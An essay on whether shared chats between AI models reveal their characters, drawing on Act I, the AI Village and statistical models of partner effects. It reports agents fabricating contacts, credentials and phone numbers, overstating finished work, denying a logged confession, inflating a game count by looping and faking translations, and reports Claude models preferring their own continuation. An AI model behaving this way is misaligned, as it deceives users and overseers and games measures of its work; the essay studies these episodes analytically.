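# Comparing the characters of AI models by watching them in a shared chat

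## How shared chats between AI models work, and what people conclude from them

A shared chat is a conversation in which two or more AI models, often with people present, read and answer each other's messages. The models are large language models, the programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The chats usually run on Discord, a group messaging service, or on a purpose-built website. Independent researchers, enthusiasts and a few small non-profits run them, partly to see what happens and partly to compare the models. When several models answer the same message, one may seem patient and another scattered or gloomy. Observers tend to read these differences as differences in character, meaning the traits a model shows consistently across conversations, such as warmth, bluntness or a habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

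How much we can learn about models' characters from a shared chat depends a good deal on how the chat works, starting with how a single model writes a message.

### How a model writes a message

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which its maker fixes during training, together with a procedure for applying them to text. It writes each message using only those numbers and its context, the text that software gives it at that moment. The context may include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model, placed at the start), the conversation so far, and notes from earlier sessions. When a product seems to remember its user, the software has added saved notes to the context. In an interview from early 2026, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, who works on the AI Village, a long-running public experiment with AI agents,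 compared the model's position to amnesia, because at every call it has to work out what has been going on from its notes and the written record.

The model produces its message one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of drawing it is

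p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature favours the token with the highest score, and a high one gives the rest more of a chance.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would open its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "No" 30% and "Hm" 10%. Two runs from the same context then start with the same word with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The other 54% of the time they start with different words, and the rest of each reply builds on its first word. Halving the temperature squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Sure" to about 78%. An observer therefore can't tell from one curt reply in a chat whether the model is curt nine times in ten or one time in ten.

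A participant in the chat, or bot, is also distinct from the model it runs on. It consists of a model, a name, whatever part of the chat history its software supplies, and usually a system prompt. Several bots can run on the same model. Act I, a 2024 Discord project, was organised by ampdot, who raised money for it on the funding site Manifund. There ampdot told a commenter that two of the invented participants, Keltham (from the online fiction *Project Lawful*) and January, ran on Claude 3 Opus, and that all the other invented ones ran on the base version of Meta's Llama 405B. A base model has had only the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and will continue a document in whatever voice it sets up. The Instruct version has had further training as an assistant.

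Names can also mislead in the opposite direction. One scene ampdot singled out was a debate between Llama 405B Instruct and a base model imitating Claude Opus, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet trying to moderate. Anyone who attributed the imitation's behavior to Claude Opus would have been describing a different model.

### One round of a shared chat

The software around a model, which engineers call its scaffolding, determines what the model sees, when it speaks and what it remembers. Anima Labs' *ChapterX*, the web page of a program that connects models to Discord, describes the stages clearly enough to trace one message through them.

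When someone posts a question in a channel with four bots and a few people, each bot's software fetches the recent messages and decides whether its bot should reply. Some bots answer only when a message mentions them, some take turns in a fixed order, and some programs leave the decision partly to chance. If the bot is to reply, the software builds its context, typically the system prompt followed by the latest messages. The sample settings for ChapterX use a window of 400 messages and a temperature of 1.0. The software sends the context to the model's provider in the required format, and the model samples a reply. If the reply includes a request to use a tool, such as a web search, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It then posts the final text under the bot's name.

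The posted reply becomes a new message, and the software for each of the other three bots repeats the same stages with that message added to the history. Each model receives the text its own software has put together, rather than the channel as a person sees it on Discord. Two bots in the same channel can have different system prompts, history lengths and temperatures.

The software also has to put a conversation with many speakers into a form the model can use, usually in one of two ways. The first, which ChapterX calls prefill mode, is a transcript laid out like a play script, with each speaker's name before their message. The transcript ends with "Claude:", and the model continues from there by writing Claude's next message. ChapterX's other mode, chat mode, uses the format that AI companies designed for a conversation between one person and one assistant, in which "user" and "assistant"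 messages alternate. The bot's own earlier messages go into the assistant turns. Everyone else's, human or AI, go into the user turns, so the software usually includes each speaker's name in the text.

The format could easily affect an observer's impression of a model. In a transcript, the model is one speaker among several, and none of them has the role of serving the others. In chat mode, everyone else's messages appear in the user turn, where assistant training has taught the model to expect a person who wants help. A model that seems eager to please the other bots may be responding partly to that. ampdot evidently thought the format made a difference, since the aims of Act I on Manifund included exploring models "without the use of an assistant-style prompt template".

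The participants in the AI Village are agents, meaning models that operate software as well as write text, and each has its own computer. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026) describes the loop they run in. The server sends the agent a prompt containing basic information about its situation and tools, the agent's own memory notes, and the latest events, including recent messages in the group chat. The agent replies by choosing one action from a menu, such as clicking, typing or sending a chat message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. An agent therefore talks whenever its sampled reply is a chat message, and how often that happens in an hour depends on how quickly its provider's servers return replies.

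### Act I, the AI Village and Anima Labs

According to ampdot, Act I began when ampdot was developing a "pro-social" AI entity and wanted it to grow up among other AIs instead of in a sterile environment. Its stated purpose on Manifund was to anticipate a future with many independently controlled AI systems. ampdot considered the usual method of evaluation contrived, in which a researcher submits fixed questions and an assistant answers them. In Act I, researchers and AIs were to be "coequal members" who could reply at the same time, choose whom to talk to, and start and leave conversations. The AIs included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 405B Instruct, Hermes 3 405B (a further-trained Llama) and a number of fictional or historical figures. ampdot counted roughly 20 to 30 human participants, with three or four typically active for several hours on a given day. The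 most active was janus, the author of *Simulators*, an essay on language models as simulators of characters. The AIs were not left to talk to each other in unattended loops.

Act I spent about $1,500 a month on model usage, beyond the free research access it had from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its funding tiers ranged from $3,000, to keep going past mid-September, to $60,000, to buy hardware. New members needed an invitation and the approval of two moderators. Outsiders mostly saw screenshots and excerpts that members chose to post on Twitter, and ampdot said the project was most likely to fail by not spreading its findings among researchers. One supporter, Ivan Vendrov, called it one of the most interesting lines of research but complained in the same comment that it was hard to follow the project's current state.

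The AI Village is far more open. AI Digest, a charity that follows what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as possible. In *Introducing the AI Village*, Binksmith reported that the agents had raised $300 after a week. AI Digest has since set them a new goal every week or every few weeks, such as organising a real-life event, selling merchandise, playing chess or reducing global poverty. Viewers can watch live or read the logs, and in the first months they could also post in the chat. By June 2026, according to Binksmith, the Village had more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, at a cost of around $10,000 a month. He added that the staff usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest, so an agent's rank affects which others it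 usually talks to. Kozobarich, an outside observer, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, written later that summer. She calls the Village a field site and says it is not a controlled experiment.

janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs in 2025 as a non-profit research institute in San Francisco, and it carries on much of Act I's approach. Anima Labs describes its method as naturalistic observation in Discord communities and long-running dialogues between several models, on the ground that isolated evaluations "miss most of what's interesting". It has also built instruments. ChapterX, whose stages appear above, exists so that a researcher can know exactly what a model saw at any moment. It logs the Discord messages, the request that went to the model, the reply and any use of tools. A pinned message in a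 channel is enough to change the model or the temperature there, and a new thread started from an earlier message forks the conversation. The logging in particular is a real advance on the screenshot. When a bot makes a striking remark, a researcher can open the log and check which text the model was answering, and whether the sentence that seems to have provoked the remark was in its context at all.

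### The character sketches

The best-known comparison from Act I, with Claude 3 Opus as the steady model and Llama 405B as the erratic one, rests on individual incidents. According to ampdot's account on Manifund, Llama 405B Instruct once produced a run of apparently random "junk" tokens and then became coherent again without help. Another time, the bot playing François Arago, the nineteenth-century French physicist, asked Opus to bring Llama back into coherence, and Opus did. ampdot offers these incidents as glimpses of life in the server and as a sign that different models can steady one another, but doesn't count how often either model became incoherent. If ampdot's list of which bot ran on which model was accurate at the time, Arago was running on the base version of Llama 405B. The bot that noticed the problem and asked for help would then share its origins with the bot that had the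 problem, so "erratic" doesn't fit the whole family well.

The Village has produced many more sketches, most of them by Tekofsky. She wrote *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, which is half analysis and half comedy, after five months and 11 models. She credits the Claudes with "inexorable earnestness" because they keep working at the task. She calls OpenAI's models "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts", chiefly because of o3, which for weeks preferred filling a master spreadsheet to pursuing the Village's goals and which invented contact lists, budgets and a phone. She describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tortured artist. It came to believe it was trapped and published a cry for help, but after a pep talk from the staff it became an agent that never gave up. xAI's Grok 4 struck her as surprisingly bland, but it had been in the Village for only one week. She later reported that the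 staff retired it because it could not use the tools.

Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* covers 24 weeks and 12 agents, which ran for between 2 and 286 hours. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had passed 200 hours, and no other agent had more than 50. Tekofsky had joked that GPT-4.1 had to be sent to bed like a toddler to stop it flooding the chat. Her count confirmed that it was the chattiest agent apart from one that ran for only two hours, but she attributed this mostly to the speed of the providers' servers and to the scaffolding. She also scored the agents' messages with VADER, a word list that marks words as positive or negative. Every agent came out mostly neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a reputation for suffering, scored barely higher on negative wording than o3, and lower than Claude Opus 4.1. Its negative scores peaked around 15 July, at the end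 of the merchandise contest, when it posted its cry for help. This crude method will miss gloomy messages written in neutral words, but the result suggests that Gemini's reputation came largely from one dramatic fortnight.

By the end of 2025 the number of models had grown to 19 and the number of goals to 16, and Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* revised the sketches. Claude agents had led on nearly every goal. Claude Opus 4, for example, won the merchandise contest with a profit of $126 against about $40 for its competitors. Despite their earnestness, Claude agents also exaggerated what they had done. Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 benchmark tests when it had finished a fraction of them. o3 had wasted more than eight hours of each other agent's time with a 93-person contact list that did not exist, and GPT-5 shared o3's weakness for spreadsheets, but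 GPT-5.2 showed neither fault. Where Gemini 2.5 Pro had despaired, Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks without expressing distress. Gemini thus went from despairing to persistent twice, once within a single agent after the pep talk and once between two versions of the model, and only the change between versions could be evidence about Google's training. Each model had only one running copy with one accumulated memory, and Tekofsky describes the Village as an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour can happen but not how common it is.

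Tekofsky has some stronger evidence about o3, though it comes from one test that she recounted from memory in the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. The staff can start a side village in which the agents have no memories yet, and in one of these she asked each model to open a Twitter account. The Claudes refused on ethical grounds or got stuck on a CAPTCHA, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 said that it couldn't, then made up a handle and a password and reported those. It had no memories, so months of muddled notes can't explain the invention. Tekofsky adds that the long-running agents sometimes raise no objection to things that fresh copies refuse. She also called the Claudes very stable and alike from one version to the next, and the GPT models "kind of all over the place". She settled on "creative" for the Geminis because she was unsure what a fair word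 would be. She uses this kind of psychology mainly to generate hypotheses.

Kozobarich and Horwitz, two long-term viewers with no tie to the project, took a darker view of the newer Gemini than Tekofsky did in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, published on AI Digest's site in February 2026, the same month as her review. They contrast the "diligent and cooperative" Claudes with the Geminis, whom they call the Village's "resident tragedians". They describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as a martyred middle manager who names and catalogues every bug. They find Gemini 3 Pro more competent, but say it treats ordinary chores as military operations and suspects that it is inside a test. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can carry on through every setback, as Tekofsky reports, and still describe the setbacks as enemy action. Which trait an observer reports depends on whether they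 watch what the agent does or read what it writes. Kozobarich and Horwitz draw on many hours of viewing, but call their piece "far from a rigorous or scientific document".

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not settle down for good. In July 2026, after it had run for more than 1,427 hours, AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reported that it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming proof of an adversary working through the system. This time the staff asked the other agents to help it. Its profile page, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, has since logged 2,038 active hours and 43,181 messages, which probably makes it one of the most closely documented agents anywhere. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the character summary on that page, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. It also wrote the summary on AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which has the same warning and describes the newer Gemini,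 after 1,166 hours, as the Village's "tireless implementer" and the agent most likely to announce a victory slightly early. A reader who uses these summaries to compare Claude with Gemini is therefore relying on Claude's description of Gemini.

Most people who compare models this way have seen much less than the Village's regulars. The Indian news site ThePrint recently reported a typical case in *A human put Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek in a room*. Arsen Revazov, an author with a book on the subject coming out, wrote a prompt to make a point at a marketing conference. It set five models arguing about the death of the author and told them not to waffle, repeat themselves or defend a position too hard. Gemini opened by saying that humans had sunk from the crown of creation to "Toaster Whisperers". ChatGPT took offence at the comparison with a toaster. Grok mocked all of them as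 soon as it joined, DeepSeek argued that no author was ever alone, and Claude closed by graciously acknowledging everyone.

These vivid portraits rest on a single debate. Revazov, who had a slight bias towards Claude according to ThePrint, called it a "melancholic academic". Several of the other labels came from Grok, which called Claude a bore, ChatGPT pompous and Gemini cynical after hearing them speak.

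## Whether a shared chat is a natural experiment

The character sketches all rest on the inference that if several models behaved differently in the same conversation, the difference must lie in the models. Whether a shared chat is a natural experiment, as researchers in medicine and economics call a ready-made comparison, depends on how each model came to be in its position in the chat.

### What makes an experiment natural

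The classic natural experiment is John Snow's study of cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow suspected that the disease spread through water, and in one part of the city the customers of two water companies lived side by side. According to the University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"*, the Lambeth company drew its water from the Thames upriver of the sewage discharge, and the Southwark and Vauxhall company drew its water downriver of it. Snow wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Pittsburgh, that this arrangement had divided 300,000 people into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge". He checked that each company supplied both rich and poor. *The role of natural experiments in hepatology research* reports that cholera was ten times as common in the households with downstream water. Because the two groups were otherwise so alike,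 the water was the best remaining explanation.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher assigns subjects to treatments. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, requires the researcher to design the assignment, know how probable each possible assignment was, and carry it out with a physical device, such as a deck of cards, that cannot respond to the subjects. In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control sorts the subjects, and the researcher has to argue that it did so as if at random. In plain observation, no such outside process exists, and the subjects often sort themselves. John Snow's cholera study would have been plain observation if Londoners had picked their water company for its price.

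Scholars disagree about how much "as if at random" implies. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, prefer a broader definition because the phrase is hard to pin down, but they still want the groups to be otherwise similar. Titiunik argues that a haphazard process need not produce comparable groups. She imagines choosing among paper applications by blowing a fan at the pile and taking the ones that fall to the floor. If the pile is alphabetical and the top sheets blow off more easily, names from the first half of the alphabet will win more often, and the winners will probably differ from the losers in ethnicity too. Similarly, nobody plans which bot answers first in a Discord channel, but a bot with a fast provider may do so repeatedly.

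The trouble in such cases comes from a confounder, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) defines as a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The survey's example is age in a comparison of two medicines. Suppose 90% of young patients and 50% of old patients recover on either medicine. If doctors give medicine A to 80 young and 20 old patients, and medicine B to 20 young and 80 old ones, 82% recover on A and 58% on B, entirely because of the difference in age. In a comparison of models, a confounder is anything that differs along with the model and could explain the difference in behavior.

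In Snow's cholera study, each household received water from one of two companies. In a shared chat, a place in the conversation, with its instructions, neighbours and turn to speak, corresponds to a household, and the model that fills it corresponds to the water. The chat is a natural experiment only if whatever determined which model filled each place had nothing to do with how a speaker in that place would behave.

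### The argument and its four premises

Written out in full, the inference from a shared chat to the models' characters goes as follows.

1. Every model in the chat faces the same situation.
2. Nothing but the model differs between the participants.
3. What the observer saw is typical of each model.
4. Conduct in company reveals the model's own character.

Therefore, the differences in conduct are differences in character.

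The conclusion needs all four, because a fair comparison made only once might have come out differently the next day, and a difference that appeared every day might still be a product of the group.

**Models in a shared chat don't all face the same situation.** Suppose four bots in a channel answer in a fixed order. A person asks a 40-word question, and each bot replies with 100 words. The first bot has read 40 words when it replies, and the last has read 340, most of them by other bots. In the second round, the four have read 440, 540, 640 and 740 words, so no two bots ever answer the same text.

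If all four bots answer at the same moment, they respond to the same conversation only in the opening round. Once each has spoken, all four read the same five messages, but each reads a different one as its own, whichever format the software uses. A model that opened with a joke is now continuing a conversation in which it jokes, while the others are not. Strictly, then, the premise holds only for a single simultaneous reply, which four separate chats would produce just as well. The agents' situations differ even more in the AI Village. According to the project's AI Village FAQ, each agent also reads a record of its own thoughts and computer actions, which the other agents' prompts leave out.

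A shared chat is a natural experiment on character only if the model is the only difference between the agents, and the Village agents also differ in their tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the staff gave it a command line instead of a view of its screen, and it sometimes has to ask other agents to do jobs that need a mouse. If an observer counted how often each agent asks another for help and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out near the top, it might seem unusually humble or needy, but the missing screen would be enough to explain the requests.

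The staff have some evidence that the software around a model matters less than one might fear. They added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in scaffolding based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. But this comparison covers only one model, and the copies' manner could have changed even if their competence did not. The bots in Act I also had different prompts, and a prompt can change a bot's manner far more directly than a different set of tools can.

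What an observer sees in a single exchange may not be typical. Suppose one model jokes in 20% of its replies and another in 40%, and neither affects the other. An observer who sees one reply from each will find no difference 56% of the time, because both joke or neither does. The model that jokes more often will look funnier 32% of the time, and the other will look funnier 12% of the time. So when a single exchange shows a difference, it points the wrong way more than one time in four, even though one model jokes twice as often as the other.

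The same problem affects much larger studies. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends giving an agent a long, messy, real task and reading its logs closely, and counts the AI Village among its examples. But it says such evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", because researchers run them only a few times and results can vary more between runs than between agents. Tekofsky, who wrote most of the Village's character sketches, is a co-author.

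A model's behaviour in a shared chat may come partly from the other models there rather than from its own character. On Manifund, ampdot, the organiser of Act I, listed among the project's discoveries that refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had spread to other bots, and that Gemini had picked up behaviours from the base models in the server. An observer who met Gemini only there might have mistaken those behaviours for its own character. Copying can also hide a real difference, since two models that talk for long enough may come to sound alike. This influence makes it hard to say what a model's own character is, which the next section discusses.

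### Sorting by capability in the AI Village

The argument depends on models being assigned to places in a chat as if at random, but the AI Village assigns them largely by capability. The most capable model from each leading developer goes to a room called #best, along with the best open-source model, and all the others go to #rest. The staff wanted to watch the newest models interact without distraction from their less capable predecessors, and to see how the older and smaller models fared.

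On 8 June 2026 the two rooms also received different goals, in a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). The #best room, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, was to organise a real event in San Francisco, with a budget of $1,000 and a week of help from an experienced event organiser. The #rest room was told, "Surprise each other!" Over the following days Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers and wrote checklists for the human helpers. In #rest, Claude Opus 4.7 published a bestiary that portrayed the agents as animals, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote imaginary letters from moments in the Village's history. Each agent was doing what its room's instructions asked, but someone who read only the transcripts might conclude that Anthropic had trained the whimsy out of Claude between versions 4.7 and 4.8. The account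 of the week was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model with its own agent in #rest, and it carries a warning about inaccuracies.

The next week, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), the newer models in #best built a website of first-aid advice on 14 topics. The older models in #rest, told to beat as many games as they could, ran up millions of "completions" by looping through arithmetic problems until a staff member stopped them. This doesn't necessarily show that the newer models are conscientious and the older ones are cheats, because the games goal came with a count that a loop could inflate. There was also a shortcut in #best, where Kimi K2.6 proposed publishing translations of the advice that turned out to be the English text with a language tag in front, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught it.

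Comparisons between agents in the same room are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished no games that week and kept investigating what it called a hostile environment, while the agents around it completed sixteen different games after the staff member's correction. They all shared a room, a goal and a week, so none of those can explain the contrast, but Gemini's own accumulated notes could.

In March the staff had come closer to a fair test of the rooms. AI Digest's *Test your game* (2026) describes how they gave both rooms the same role-playing game and told each to improve it and ignore the other's version. The #best agents gave the game a coherent fantasy world and a new name, *Chronicles of Aethermere*. The #rest agents added systems, including 54 achievements, an arena and rival factions. The goal was the same for both rooms, so it can't explain this difference, but group size might.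 Three agents worked in #best and all the others in #rest, and a larger group may produce more separate features. Each room also did the task only once.

By Titiunik's definitions, the rooms don't qualify as a natural experiment. Both a controlled and a natural experiment require every subject to have some chance of landing in either group, but the most capable Claude goes to #best every time. Outside circumstances didn't sort the models either, since the staff wrote the rule. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* uses the term quasi-experiment broadly enough to cover studies in which researchers assign the groups without randomising, and that is probably the nearest label for the game week. In Act I, members could come, go and choose their company, so they selected their own groups, and self-selection is what separates plain observation from an experiment.

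An outside event did once change the Village much as one had changed Snow's London. Just after midnight on 13 June, the day of the event the agents had been planning, the staff announced that Claude Fable 5 would be absent because a US government export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend all access to the model. Nobody in the Village had chosen which agent would be removed, but comparing the other agents before and after would not isolate Fable 5's effect on them, because that day they also went from planning the event to speaking live to the people attending it. The following week's log lists Fable 5 as present in #best and silent throughout, despite two automated nudges. The suspension is a much more likely explanation for that silence than the model's character.

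### What the method is good for

A shared chat does have a real advantage over separate conversations, because the topic and the moment are common to everyone in it. Suppose an observer scores how solemn model m is in conversation c, and the score is a sum of three parts:

y_mc = a_m + t_c + e_mc

Here a_m is the model's usual solemnity, t_c is what the topic and mood of the conversation add for every speaker, and e_mc is everything else that affected that model on that occasion. If one model is talking about a funeral and another about football, the difference between their scores includes the difference between the topics. When both are in the same chat, t_c is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

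y_1c − y_2c = (a_1 − a_2) + (e_1c − e_2c)

The topic's effect cancels out only if it is the same for both models, and a topic that makes one model serious may make another flippant. The last term is the larger worry because it includes each model's place in the order, its instructions, its neighbours, the attention it gets from people, and chance. A shared chat can remove the variation due to topic, which is important, but it leaves these other sources in place.

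The other advantage is that a rich setting brings out behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. Anima Labs builds its method around this, with the rule that observation should come before synthesis. In one game in the Village, described by Kozobarich, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and anyone who rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it had rolled a one, then denied having done so. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Other agents began to doubt the record, and the one that had noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A standard test that puts a list of questions to one model could not have shown a group losing confidence in its own records. Kapoor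 and colleagues make a similar case for studying single agents this way. When they had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store, they found in its logs that it had invented a phone number for the review form.

Such an episode is what Tekofsky calls an existence proof. It can't show that other models would have behaved differently in the same position, because no other model was in that position. Anima Labs seems to accept that watching isn't enough, since it says it also runs controlled experiments. Its archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement used interviewers with very different dispositions, and the models' preference for continuing to exist held up across them. Varying the interviewer tests whether a finding depends on whom the model is talking to.

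In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their work at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish recall seeing examples of Claude's spiritual talk online before they ran their own experiments. In those experiments, copies of Claude left to talk freely repeatedly drifted into such talk. Bowman also tried to elicit apocalyptic prophecy in the style of a computer terminal, another genre from the same part of the internet, and got almost none, though he did not use the original prompts.

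Informal watching had supplied two hypotheses, and only experiments could decide between them. A shared chat can reasonably offer hypotheses about models' characters. The post that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for Carrigan, in *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, calls the Village "just one possible design" and lists features that another village could change, among them memory, goals and the mix of models. An observer who suspects that Gemini 2.5 Pro blames its surroundings when a tool fails could use such a list to decide what to vary. The observer could then give Gemini and other models the same failing tool and count how often each one blames its surroundings.

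## What a model's character means when it is in company

An observer who watches a shared chat and calls one of the models reflective could mean any of three things. The first is that the model comments on the conversation more than other models do, on average across partners. The second is that it does so with these particular partners, since a model could be reflective around Gemini and businesslike around everyone else. The third concerns partner influence, the change in one model's conduct caused by whom it is talking with. Here the observer has noticed that the other models start commenting on the conversation once this one joins. A model can score high on one of these and low on another, much as a good interviewer says little but gets other people to talk.

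### The social relations model

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. If Alan smiles at Debby all evening, he may smile at everybody, everybody may smile at her, or he may like her in particular. The example comes from *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010), which introduces a method of the same name. David Kenny (2021) recalls developing the method with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, and they described it in a 1984 chapter.

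The method treats any measurement of how one party behaves towards another as a sum. For speaker i talking with partner j,

y_ij = μ + s_i + p_j + r_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the mean of all the scores. The speaker effect s_i is speaker i's average conduct, measured as how far i tends to score above or below that mean across its partners. The partner effect p_j is j's influence on others, measured as how far speakers' scores in general rise or fall when they talk with j. The pair effect r_ij is what i does with j in particular, beyond what the other terms predict, and e_ij is noise. Someone who has watched a single conversation has only y_ij, which combines all these terms.

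Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, allows the parties to be animals, organisations or countries as well as people, so including language models is a small step. The purpose does change a little. Psychologists usually want to know how much of the variation in a behaviour comes from speakers and how much from partners, and have no special interest in any one person, whereas people who compare AI models want to know about particular models, such as Claude and Gemini.

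In the figures that Back and Kenny reproduce for human interpersonal behaviour, differences between speakers account for 31% of the variation and differences between partners for only 2%. The other 67% is pair effect and noise, which the data could not separate. Someone forming an impression of a guest at a party can therefore mostly ignore the possibility that certain other guests make everybody talkative. Whether the same is true for someone observing language models depends on how large the models' partner effects are.

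### An invented table

Suppose three models, A, B and C, talk in pairs, and a judge scores each speaker from 0 to 100 on how much it comments on the conversation itself. Copies of a model can also talk to each other, so the table includes every pairing. The numbers are invented.

| Speaker | with A | with B | with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| B | 30 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
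| C | 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 18 | 12 | 20 |

The overall mean is 20. Model A averages 32 as a speaker, so its speaker effect is +12. B's is −2 and C's is −10. Speakers average 30 when their partner is A, so A's partner effect is +10. B's is −2 and C's is −8. The predicted score for B talking with A is therefore 20 − 2 + 10 = 28. The score in the table is 30, and the extra 2 points are pair effect or noise. One measurement can't separate the two, and Back and Kenny ask for at least two observations of each pair.

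A scores higher than B with every partner, by 14 points on average. But B would look more reflective to an observer who had seen only B's chat with A, where B scored 30, and A's chat with C, where A scored 24. This is because A brings out the most commentary from its partners and C brings out the least.

Putting A and B into one conversation doesn't solve the problem. They now share a topic, but A is talking with B while B is talking with A, and they score 32 and 30. The difference an observer sees is

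y_AB − y_BA = (s_A − s_B) − (p_A − p_B) + (pair effects and noise)

which comes to 14 − 12 = 2, because the pair effects in this table cancel. Model A has more of the trait and also spreads it, so the better it is at spreading the trait, the less it stands out from its partner. In the previous section's equation for a shared chat, this influence was hidden in the last term, along with everything else that affected a model on the day.

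Self-play, a conversation between copies of the same model, distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. A scores 40 with its own copy and B scores 14 with its own, a gap of 26. Each model now influences its own copy, so the partner effects add 12 to the correct gap of 14. The correct gap is exactly halfway between the self-play gap of 26 and the shared-chat gap of 2, because averaging the two gives A and B the same partners, one A and one B each. Any common set of partners gives a sensible result here. The gap is 12 with A and C as partners, and 16 with B and C.

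Larger chats should reduce the distortion. If a model in a group of n responds to the average influence of the n − 1 others, the gap an observer sees is

(s_A − s_B) − (p_A − p_B) / (n − 1)

For a chat between A, B and C this gives 14 − 6 = 8, and for a chat of five models 14 − 3 = 11. Real groups may not follow this average, since one insistent speaker can set the tone for everyone. But a model's company never includes the model itself, and in a small chat that makes a considerable difference.

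The textbook version of the social relations model has no self-pairs, because a person can't talk with a copy of themselves. In the usual design, the round robin, everyone interacts with everyone else, and Back and Kenny show it as a grid with an empty diagonal. Kenny notes in *Mathematics of the SRM* that the missing diagonal complicates the estimates. In the invented table, deleting the self-pairs leaves A with a plain average of 28 and B with 20, which understates the gap between them because only B's average includes a chat with A. Fitting the speaker and partner effects together to the remaining six scores brings the gap back to 14. Kenny's software needs groups of at least four for this kind of analysis. Experimenters who work with AI models can fill the diagonal by having copies of the same model talk to each other.

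### Debates between seven models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran something close to this design with real models. They had two models debate each of 20 controversial topics, including zoos, school uniforms, the death penalty and the four-day working week, for 20 turns. The system prompt placed both in "a vibrant online discussion forum", assigned one to the supporting side and the other to the opposing side, and gave each a set of reasons that it was told it intrinsically believed. Each debate opened with a neutral remark on the topic. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models. Seven models took part in the mixed pairs: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared only in ten-turn debates with itself, because of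 its cost.

To compare debates, Ko and Geiping used an embedding, a program that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated each list as a position in a 384-dimensional space and subtracted the average position of all messages on the same topic, so that two models wouldn't look alike just because both were discussing zoos. Then they recorded each model's endpoint, the position of its last message.

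In self-play, the debates started in much the same place and drifted apart, each model tending towards its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, after the states towards which a physical system settles. The pattern held when they replaced the two debating roles with neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

The statistic Ko and Geiping use to show that the regions are separate is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. All eight models score above one, which Ko and Geiping read as separation, but no model could score below one. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the first set plus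 the average squared distance of the second set from the first set's centre, so the statistic is always one plus a term that can't be negative. That term, which Ko and Geiping report in an appendix, is more informative. It ranges from 3.08 for Gemini Flash to 0.50 for Nemotron. For four of the eight models it is below one, which means that the nearest rival's endpoints were, on average, closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own endpoints were. The models probably do end their self-play debates in different places, but the regions are wide and several overlap.

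Self-play then serves as the baseline for the mixed pairs. Let h_A be the endpoint of model A on some topic in self-play, and m_A|B its endpoint on the same topic when it debates B. The partnerward pull on A is the fraction of the way from h_A to h_B that A has travelled:

α_A|B = (m_A|B − h_A) · (h_B − h_A) / |h_B − h_A|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the products, which picks out the part of A's movement that lies in B's direction. A's dominance over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A:

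Δ_A≻B = α_B|A − α_A|B

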